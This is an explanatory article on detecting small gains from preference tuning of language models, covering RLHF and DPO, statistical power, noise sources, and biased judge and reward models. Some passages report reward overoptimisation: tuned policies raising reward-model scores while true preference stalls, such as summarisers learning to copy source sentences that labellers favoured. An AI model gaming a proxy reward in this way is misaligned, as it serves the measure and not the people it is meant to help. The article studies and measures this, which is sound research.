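# Detecting small improvements in preference-tuned language models when reward evaluation is noisy

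## What preference tuning optimises and what counts as a small gain

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to a model that can already follow instructions. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI singled out as crucial to the first ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its effect as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A tuned model therefore can't be marked against an answer key, and a person or an automated judge has to decide whether it improved.

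Early gains from preference tuning were easy to detect. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers chose the tuned model's text over the untuned model's 86 to 88% of the time. Developers now often compare two tuned models that differ only in data, settings or training length, and the gap may be a few percentage points. A test with a few hundred comparisons can easily miss a gap that small, or show one that doesn't exist.

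### How RLHF works

Preference tuning starts from a model already trained on example answers. A frozen copy of this model is the reference model, π_ref. For each of many prompts x, the model produces two responses and a person picks the better one.

These choices then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response y. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons which, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out, also underlies the Elo ratings of chess:

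P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one score unit is preferred with probability 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also ranks all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

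The last step trains the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward-model score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, equal to β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy, measured in nats. At 1 nat, the policy gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model gives them, on a geometric average.

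*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In the paper's style tasks, it also helped keep the text coherent, since labellers judged only style. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026.

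Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the problem above: the policy that maximises J is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore replaces the reward scores with the policy's own log-ratios and trains on the preference pairs directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as still present, built in through the reference model. DPO training minimises a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, so measuring J for a DPO model requires scoring fresh responses with a reward model.

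### Score, objective and preference

Reports of a successful tuning run often do not distinguish between the reward-model score E[r], the training objective J, and true preference, meaning what people in the intended population would prefer.

The objective J is the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.05 and further training raises the average score by 0.10 but moves the policy another 3 nats from the reference model, J falls by 0.05. If a different run keeps the score level but uses 2 nats fewer, J rises by 0.10. How much this matters depends on β. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β at 0.001. Their divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the whole penalty was usually under 0.1 score units, and they suspected it might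 be unnecessary. A penalty of that size is negligible next to the large gains they were after, but not next to a gain of 0.1.

True preference can differ from both the reward model's score and the labellers' judgements. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the tuned models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers strongly preferred these summaries to ones written by people, so the training had worked by the measure it optimised. The researchers disagreed after looking at the same material. They found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that evaluating a model with the same labellers who trained it shows that the model has learned to fit their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what people care about.

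A gap between reward scores and human preference need not come from badly briefed judges. Bai and colleagues found one even when the judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers whose choices had trained the reward model. The crowdworkers preferred the tuned models by a wide margin, but not by as much as the reward scores predicted. The predictions had been good on ordinary held-out pairs, and very good for the reward model trained on helpfulness data alone. They became less accurate as training pushed scores higher, beyond most of the data the reward model had seen. If training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while true preference stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward is only a proxy for what people prefer.

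The error can run the other way, with an improvement that costs reward. Bai and colleagues wrote a test case in which one answer to a question about US elections admits ignorance and the other is fluent and subtly wrong. Their reward models strongly favoured the wrong one. A policy that learned to admit ignorance in such cases would lose score while becoming more honest. (The researchers wrote both answers by hand, and the reward models had learned only from model-written text, so this may overstate how often it happens.)

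We can check whether the optimiser raised its own objective by computation alone, by sampling responses, scoring them and subtracting the penalty. Whether people prefer the result is a separate question, which requires human judgments or a substitute for them whose errors have been measured.

### Units for a gain

A gain in reward is measured in score units or in standard deviations of the score. A gain in preference is usually measured as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the tuned model's response beats the baseline's. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the preference margin δ, which is the win rate minus one half. Preference gains can also be expressed in Elo points, where a lead of D points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The Bradley-Terry model also makes the win rate a logistic function of the score difference, so Bai and colleagues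 could convert reward scores to Elo at about 174 points per unit.

Converting a gain in average reward into a win rate requires an assumption about how rewards are distributed. Suppose that on any given prompt the baseline's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that tuning raises the mean by 0.1s without changing the spread. If we draw one response independently from each model, the difference between their rewards is normal with mean 0.1s and standard deviation s√2, because the two variances add. The tuned response therefore has the higher reward with probability Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 52.8%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This win rate corresponds to an Elo gain of 400 · log₁₀(0.528/0.472), or roughly 20 points.

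| Rise in mean reward (standard deviations) | Win rate | Margin δ | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.4% | 0.014 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 0.028 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 0.056 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 0.138 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 0.356 | 309 |

The bottom row is about where the GPT‑2 results of 2019 fall. The rest of the table needs some care in use.

The win rates in the table are for a judge who always picks the response with the higher reward. If people instead choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and s is one score unit, the same rise of 0.1 gives a win rate of only 51.8%, or 13 Elo. The relevant spread is among responses to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to unit variance across all prompts. That variance includes differences between prompts, which cancel when both models answer the same prompt, so a rise of 0.1 on such a scale corresponds to a somewhat higher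 win rate than the table gives.

The assumption of a normal distribution also matters. If tuning makes one response in five much better and the other four slightly worse, the mean reward rises but the tuned model loses most of its comparisons.

The handling of ties also affects the win rate. Lee drops them, so δ describes only decisive judgements. If three in ten comparisons are ties, counting each as half a win lowers a 52.8% win rate to 52.0% with no change in either model.

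### Small relative to what?

No fixed cut-off defines a small gain. Lee varies the cut-off but most often uses a margin of 0.10 (a 60% win rate, or 70 Elo). On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, 17.6% of the well-sampled pairs of models fell within that margin. The median margin was much larger, at 0.32, which Lee attributes to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Two versions of one tuned model are presumably closer together than most Arena pairs. Lee estimates that reliably detecting a margin of 0.05 takes about a thousand judgements, and the 20-Elo gain worked out above is little more than half that margin.

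Whether a gain is small in practice depends on the test, and four terms describe the size of gain a test can detect. One example is a test that collects 500 decisive judgements, each from a different person on a different prompt.

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one across repeats of the test with fresh prompts, responses and judges. For a win rate near 50% over 500 comparisons, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

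The significance level is the accepted risk of reporting a difference between models that do not differ. At the usual 5% level, a measured win rate is significant if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which here means above 54.4% or below 45.6%.

Power is the probability that the test announces a difference when there is a real one of a stated size. For a true win rate of 52.8%, this test has a power of about 24%. (Statisticians write power as 1 − β, with a β that has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

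The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that a test would detect with a chosen probability, called its power and usually set at 80%. At that power it is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6.3 percentage points, equivalent to a win rate of 56.3% or a lead of about 44 Elo. The minimum detectable effect depends on the design of the test as well as on the models. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces it from 13.2% to 7.5%.

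Not all published minimum detectable differences assume the conventional 80% power. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points and a minimum detectable difference of 8 points for a question-by-question comparison of two models on a 164-question test. Eight points is two standard errors, roughly the threshold for significance, so a true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time. At 80% power, the minimum detectable difference would be about 11 points.

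### "No significant difference"

With 500 judgements, a real gain of 20 Elo produces a result of "no significant difference" about three times out of four. If the measured win rate is 51%, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 46.6% to 55.4%. That range includes no gain, a 20-Elo gain and a 20-Elo loss. Lee argues that human evaluations are often inconclusive because they have too few judgements to detect the effect, and recommends reporting such comparisons as underpowered.

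Showing that two models are practically the same requires a different test. The evaluator sets bounds in advance on how large a difference would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure, along with a check on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero by construction. If the bounds are 2 points either side of a 50% win rate, a test of 500 judgements cannot establish equivalence, because its interval extends more than 4 points each way.

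Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the 500-judgement test, a measured win rate must be at least 54.4% to count as a significant win, so when the true win rate is 52.8%, every significant win overstates the margin over 50% by more than half.

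## Where the noise in a measured gain comes from

The standard error of 2.2 percentage points in the 500-judgement test combines several kinds of error, because each judgement used a new prompt, a new response from each model and a new judge. It doesn't include variation between training runs, because the test compared only two trained models. These errors are worth separating because they have different remedies. Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't make the prompts more representative, and further testing of one trained model can't show how a second training run would have turned out.

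Prompt noise arises because the gain differs between prompts and a test uses only some of them. If tuning has improved a model's cooking advice and slightly damaged its poetry, the measured gain depends on how many poetry prompts the test includes. Response noise arises because a language model normally samples its answers, so the same prompt can get both good and poor ones. Scorer noise is inconsistency in the person, judge model or reward model that grades the responses. Run-to-run variation is the difference between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training data.

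### The variance of a mean difference

Suppose an evaluator gives the same N prompts to a tuned model and a baseline, samples K responses per prompt from each, and scores them all with one reward model. For each prompt, she subtracts the baseline's average score from the tuned model's. The measured gain is the mean of these N differences. Because the comparison is paired, anything that shifts both models' scores on a prompt by the same amount cancels.

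The difference on a single prompt strays from the overall gain partly because the prompt itself is unusual. Call the variance of the true gain across prompts τ², where the true gain on a prompt is the difference that unlimited sampling would reveal. The difference also strays because K responses are only a sample. If the scores of single responses to one prompt have variance σ², the average of K of them has variance σ²/K. The two models sample independently, so their errors add, which gives 2σ²/K. By the law of total variance, the variance of the difference on a randomly chosen prompt is the sum of the two parts, τ² + 2σ²/K. Averaging over N independently chosen prompts divides this by N:

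Var(measured gain) = (τ² + 2σ²/K) / N.

The standard error of the measured gain is the square root of its variance. Suppose scores are scaled so that σ = 1, the gain varies across prompts with a standard deviation of τ = 0.3, and there are 500 prompts. With one response per model per prompt, the standard error is √((0.09 + 2)/500), or about 0.065. With eight, it is √((0.09 + 0.25)/500), or about 0.026. With unlimited responses, only the variation across prompts remains, and the standard error is about 0.013.

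These errors apply to two particular trained models. A comparison of the recipes that produced them must also account for variation between training runs. If a model's average score over all possible prompts varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, comparing one run of each recipe adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to the variance of the measured gain.

| Responses per model per prompt (K) | Error when comparing two trained models | Error when comparing two recipes, one run each |
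|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| Unlimited | 0.013 | 0.044 |

A true gain of 0.1 in these units is the 20-Elo gain worked out earlier. It is 1.5 standard errors at K = 1 and 3.8 at K = 8, but only 2.0 at K = 8 once the claim is about recipes. More test prompts cannot repair this. Even an infinite supply would leave an error of 0.042, because every prompt goes to the same two lucky or unlucky models. Ten runs of each recipe would bring that part down to 0.013. (If the baseline is the frozen reference model, only the tuned model's run is a matter of luck, and the error at K = 8 is 0.040.)

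### How large the parts are in practice

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* applied the same decomposition to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. Wang calls prompt noise "data noise" and response noise "prediction noise". In paired comparisons, response noise was usually larger than prompt noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang used about 1,000 sampled answers per problem from each model, and the prompt part of the standard error was typically less than half the response part. Wang attributes this to current language models learning from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability. Subtracting scores question by question then removes most of the variation between questions but leaves the randomness of the answers.

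What this is worth shows up on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Wang gives these rounded figures for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
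| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either pairing or averaging alone removes about a third of the error. Doing both removes most of it, because pairing reduces the variation between problems, averaging reduces the variation between answers, and either source accounts for most of the remaining error if it isn't reduced. The last column gives the thresholds for significance, including the 8-point figure discussed earlier.

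Wang's other demonstration, which is closer to everyday tuning, compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). The developers tested both runs during training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One run scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

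The formula predicts a rise of about that size. Wang estimated the prompt part of the error at about one sixth of the response part in these curves. Averaging five answers should then cut the standard error by a factor of 2.1 and, if the gap stays the same, raise a z-score from 1.7 to 3.6. The procedure compares the average of five checkpoints in each run instead of the last one, which is a slightly different question. It also does not reduce run-to-run variation. Five checkpoints from one run share a data order and a history, so a z-score of 3.5 between two single runs is weak evidence of what a rerun would give.

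A smooth separation between two training curves can mislead. Developers usually test every checkpoint on the same prompts, so the fluctuations in a curve reflect response noise and the effects of continued training, but not prompt noise. The common shortcut of running a whole test several times and taking the standard deviation of the results also misses prompt noise. In the worked example at K = 8, this shortcut would give an error of 0.022, while the true error is 0.026. As K grows, the shortcut's estimate would fall toward zero, while the true error would level off at 0.013.

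To estimate prompt noise directly, an evaluator has to subtract the response noise that averaging has not removed. At K = 8, the per-prompt differences in the example have a variance of 0.34, of which only 0.09 reflects real differences in the gain and the rest is response noise. In Wang's check with five answers per question, skipping this correction left an error of about 70% in the estimate, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

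### From right-or-wrong answers to reward scores

All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, which Wang lists as a limitation. The algebra is more general, because the law of total variance holds for any score with a finite variance. Pairing works for reward scores too, and probably matters more there, because it also cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

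The numbers are less portable. Wang found that the total variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy, so a reader can often guess the error bar from the accuracy alone. Reward scores offer no such shortcut, since their mean does not determine their spread, and a few extreme scores can account for much of the variance. The balance between prompt and response noise also depends on how the models generate text. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, with a similar total. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words.)

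Response noise may still dominate in preference tuning, because two versions of a model that differ by a little tuning should have similar strengths. The gain will therefore often vary less between prompts than response scores vary within a prompt. This would not hold for a recipe that helps greatly on a few kinds of prompt and does nothing elsewhere. A pilot test with a handful of responses per prompt can show which source of noise is larger for a given pair of models.

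### Noise from the scorer

A judge model that samples its verdicts can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency for repeated verdicts by the same judge at temperature 1.0, and 76% agreement between different judges. This inconsistency can matter even after averaging. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge graded 200 items per task ten times, and the resulting confidence intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

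Independent random errors by the scorer add to σ² in the variance formula. If each score has an extra error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the response variance in the example rises from 1 to 1.25 and the standard error at K = 8 rises from 0.026 to 0.028. An estimate of σ² from the observed scores already includes this error. With win-or-lose verdicts, random mistakes also move the measured win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the measured gain as well as adding noise.

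A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't reveal the noise, which appears when the model is retrained. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and had them score the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. The scores for a typical response had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this came from constant offsets that cancel when two responses are compared, but the variance of the difference between a preferred and a rejected response still averaged 2.37 on chat prompts, against 0.09 on reasoning prompts. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a ten-model ensemble whose members shared a frozen language model and differed only in the final scoring layer. Retraining whole reward models might well produce more disagreement.

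An evaluator who uses one reward model is using one member of such an ensemble. Scoring more responses will average out the reward model's errors on individual texts, but not a consistent bias towards one language model's style. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate" in its audit of automated essay marking.

### Variation between training runs

Reports of variation "across seeds" need careful reading, because a seed may control either the sampling of answers or the training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine finished models 20 times each on three maths tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They did not retrain the models, so this variation is response noise. The top of that range looks too high for a standard deviation. One of the tests, AIME'24, has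 30 questions, and if a model answers each independently, the standard deviation between repeats cannot exceed 9.1 points. The larger figures may describe the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, when the researchers retested several small models tuned by reinforcement learning, the reported improvements on AIME'24 were within the range that the untuned model covered by chance.

Studies that do vary the training seed mostly find a standard deviation between a few tenths of a point and two points of accuracy. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times each with DPO and several related methods, then tested it on 1,319 school maths problems. The models always chose the most probable next word, which removes response noise. The standard deviation was 0.61 points for DPO, 0.22 for IPO, and almost 1.8 for both KTO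 and SimPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to programming, found 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and about half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models.

Other measurements are far higher. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training corpora, all of which were smaller than this spread. This was supervised training on example answers, not preference tuning, but a single run can mislead in both cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives a standard deviation of about 5 points and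 calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each recipe.

Most of these estimates are rough. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Li's 0.61 for DPO is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.3 to nearly 4 points. A software error can also remove the variation between runs. Li's framework at first did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After the fix, the three runs averaged 49.08%.

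Retraining changes some answers more or less at random, and it can also shift performance across a whole class of questions. A large enough test averages out the random changes but not the shared shift. On Li's 1,319 problems, independent changes to single answers could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, so the figures for DPO and IPO need not involve any shared shift. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a clear case of a shared shift, in which changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect the other categories.

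Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. Significant differences turned up more often than the significance level allows on the question-answering test NQ, which points to shared shifts, but less often on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three near-identical reinforcement learning runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points, while two tests of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. Most of the apparent variation between runs on single benchmarks was therefore probably testing error.

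The 0.03 assumed in the worked example is not unusual compared with these figures. Right-or-wrong marks have a response standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a shared shift of one accuracy point is at least 0.02 in the example's units. Reward scores could vary differently, and there is a direct measurement from image generation. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image model with two methods, using three seeds for each, to raise PickScore, a reward learned from people's preferences between images. The final averages were 23.22 and 23.56, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.013 and 0.015. So a reward gain can be large compared with run-to-run variation, at least when training optimises that same reward.

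### Better checkpoint or better recipe?

A developer choosing which of two finished models to release needs to know which checkpoint is better. Variation between training runs doesn't affect that comparison, because a model that came out well by luck is still better. A developer who wants to use the same settings on the next model, or a researcher who proposes a new variant of DPO, is making a claim about a training recipe, and a single run provides only one sample of the results that recipe can produce.

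The first claim can be statistically significant even when the second is false. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 cut the error rate by 1.0 percentage point in the original run, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.0, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained with new seeds. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward produced effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of the model's behaviour. These effects differed in sign, although each was statistically significant within its own run.

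Repeated runs can also confirm that a recipe works. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applied DPO with five seeds and compared each resulting model with the same seed's model before DPO. The gain in one graded score averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across seeds. A gain a tenth as large would have been about the size of that variation.

Published error bars often support only the checkpoint claim. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives standard errors for several preference-tuning methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare each model's responses with a baseline's. The benchmark's software computes these standard errors from one set of responses, so they cannot include variation between runs. With a Llama 3 base model, DPO had a win rate of 16.8% and SimPO 13.2%, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.2 points. If those errors are independent,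 the gap is 2.0 standard errors. If each method's win rate also had a standard deviation of one point between runs, an assumption borrowed from the accuracy tests, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors.

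## How an imperfect scorer shrinks or distorts a real gain

The win rates on AlpacaEval come from a judge model, whose verdicts don't always match people's. The standard error of a win rate doesn't measure the average gap between that win rate and the share of people who prefer the tuned model. Random mistakes by the scorer make a real gain look smaller, while mistakes that favour one model can hide a gain or show one that doesn't exist.

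### Shrinkage from random mistakes

Suppose people prefer the tuned model's response on a share ½ + δ of prompts, and a scorer picks the response people prefer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The tuned model can win a comparison because its response was better and the scorer was right, or because its response was worse and the scorer was wrong. Adding the two gives the expected measured win rate:

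a(½ + δ) + (1 − a)(½ − δ) = ½ + (2a − 1)δ.

If a scorer judges each comparison correctly with probability a = 0.7, a true win rate of 52% appears as 50.8%. The standard error hardly changes, because near 50% it is about 0.5/√n for any scorer, where n is the number of comparisons. To keep the measured gain as many standard errors above 50% as it would be with a perfect scorer, the evaluator needs 1/(2a − 1)² times as many comparisons, or 6.25 times as many here.

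In the 500-judgement test, a scorer that is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7) lowers the measured win rate for a 20-Elo gain from 52.8% to 51.1%. The chance of detecting the gain falls from 24% to 8%, and about one in eleven significant results would show the tuned model losing.

The formula assumes that the scorer is equally accurate on every pair, that its mistakes do not depend on which model wrote the response, and that each pair has a right answer, but any of these assumptions can be false.

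### Accuracy on close pairs

Scorers should make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Two versions of one model tend to produce closer pairs than the ones developers use to measure a scorer's accuracy, which often come from models of different ability. For example, suppose the quality gaps between paired responses and the scorer's errors in judging those gaps both follow normal distributions. The scorer is right on 85% of pairs if the standard deviation of the gaps is twice that of the errors, 75% if the two are equal, and 65% if it is half that of the errors. An accuracy figure from pairs with large quality gaps is therefore too optimistic for a test of a small gain.

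For a given accuracy on the test's own pairs, though, the tuned model's lead shrinks less when the scorer's mistakes fall on close pairs. The two models win close pairs almost equally often, so misjudging them removes little of that lead, which comes disproportionately from pairs with a clear gap. Under the normal assumption, a small margin is multiplied by sin(π(a − ½)), which shrinks it less than 2a − 1 does if the scorer is imperfect but better than chance.

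| Accuracy on the test's pairs (a) | 52% appears as (mistakes equally likely on all pairs) | Comparisons needed | 52% appears as (mistakes mostly on close pairs) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51.6% | 1.6× | 51.9% | 1.1× |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 2.8× | 51.6% | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 50.8% | 6.3× | 51.2% | 2.9× |
| 0.6 | 50.4% | 25× | 50.6% | 10× |

Comparing average scores instead of counting wins avoids the shrinkage, since random errors in the scores average out. But it requires no fewer comparisons in the normal example, because the errors widen the spread of the scores by the same factor.

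*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a good source of measured accuracies. It introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built partly from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 strong models. Excluding ties, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of votes, and the best combination of judge models agreed with 68.6%. A crude baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8%. Taken at face value, 68.6% agreement means that a test needs about seven times as many comparisons as it would with human votes.

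The benchmark offers only weak evidence that scorers are less accurate on close pairs. On a subset of similar responses, most scorers were within about a percentage point of their overall accuracy, but similarly worded responses can differ in quality. A separate set of pairs is closer to what an evaluator of a tuned model faces, because both responses came from the same model and one was verifiably right and the other wrong. Excluding the length baseline, average accuracy on these pairs ranged from 56% to 69%, and differences in people's tastes can't explain the errors.

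### Errors that favour one model

A scorer may be more accurate when one of the two models deserves to win. Let q₁ be the probability that it picks the tuned response when people prefer the tuned response, and q₀ the probability that it picks the baseline's when people prefer the baseline's. The expected measured win rate is then

½ + (q₁ + q₀ − 1)δ + (q₁ − q₀)/2.

The middle term is the shrunken gain. The last term is a bias, which stays the same however many comparisons the evaluator runs. Suppose q₁ is 68% and q₀ is 72%. The scorer's accuracy is still about 70%, but a true win rate of 52% is measured as 48.8%. With 100,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.3 points, so the gain would look like a clear loss. If the two rates are swapped, two equally good models produce a measured win rate of 52%. At this level of accuracy, a two-point gain is completely hidden if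 q₀ is just 1.6 points higher than q₁.

Length is a likely source of such a difference, since tuning often changes how much a model writes. Frick and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the shorter response. Athene-RM-70B was 66.6% accurate overall but 55.8% accurate on these pairs, and another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, fell from 62.9% to 39.2%. Only Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was more accurate on these pairs than overall.

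If people chose the shorter response in about 40% of votes, as the length baseline's accuracy roughly implies, Athene-RM-70B must have been right on about 74% of the remaining pairs. Suppose those rates carry over to a test in which people like the two models equally, regardless of which response is longer. A tuned model that always writes the longer response would win 59% of comparisons scored by Athene-RM-70B. If its response is longer on 60% of prompts and shorter on the rest, it would win 51.8%, which could be mistaken for a small real gain.

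These figures may overstate the scorers' error. Where people usually prefer the longer answer, a vote for the shorter one is more often a minority view, and even a scorer that always predicted the majority's choice would be marked wrong on minority votes.

Developers try to remove such biases through the judge's instructions. The MT-Bench judge prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses and the assistants' names. On the pairs where people chose the shorter response, switching from one standard prompt to another lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with them from 52.3% to 45.4%. Other benchmarks test for related weaknesses, including RM-Bench, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to differences in style.

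A scorer can also arbitrarily score some answers above others that are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among right answers. If a reward model happens to score "red" above "green", a tuned model that has drifted towards "red" will appear to have improved.

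### When people disagree

So far we have assumed that each pair has a right answer, but people often disagree about which response is better. Suppose that on every prompt 55% of people prefer response B. A test with randomly chosen voters gives B a win rate of 55%, while a scorer that always picks the majority's choice gives it 100%.

This scorer agrees with 55% of individual votes, so the shrinkage formula predicts a measured win rate of 50.5%. The formula fails because the scorer's mistakes depend entirely on which response the voter prefers. It is right about every voter who prefers B and wrong about every voter who prefers A, even though it has no bias towards either model.

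A milder version of this problem arises in ordinary tests. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, a rise of 0.1 in mean reward gave a win rate of 52.8% when the higher reward always won, and 51.8% when people chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A reward model that had learned the population's rewards perfectly would give 52.8%, because the response with the higher score always wins. The margin over 50% would then be about one and a half times the margin in people's votes.

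The same perfect reward model would agree with individual votes on only about 73% of pairs, so the accuracies of 67% to 69% on Arena votes may be closer to the ceiling than they look. The perfect model exaggerates the gain and makes it easier to detect, but an evaluator who put a = 0.73 into the shrinkage formula would expect the true 51.8% to appear as 50.8% and be harder to detect. Agreement with individual votes doesn't distinguish a scorer's mistakes from differences among voters, but evaluators can separate the two by collecting several votes on each pair and measuring how often people disagree.

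### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Frick and colleagues also tested which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of a language model trained on its scores. They used each of nine reward models to tune a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The untuned model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became its preferred example for DPO. The rejected example was a response of randomly chosen rank, and they used the same ranks for all nine reward models. The nine tuned models and three untuned Llama models were then available on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

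The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human votes, how closely its ranking of the benchmark's 20 models matched the human ranking (as a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match), and the Arena score (on the Elo scale) of the model it helped tune.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
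| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
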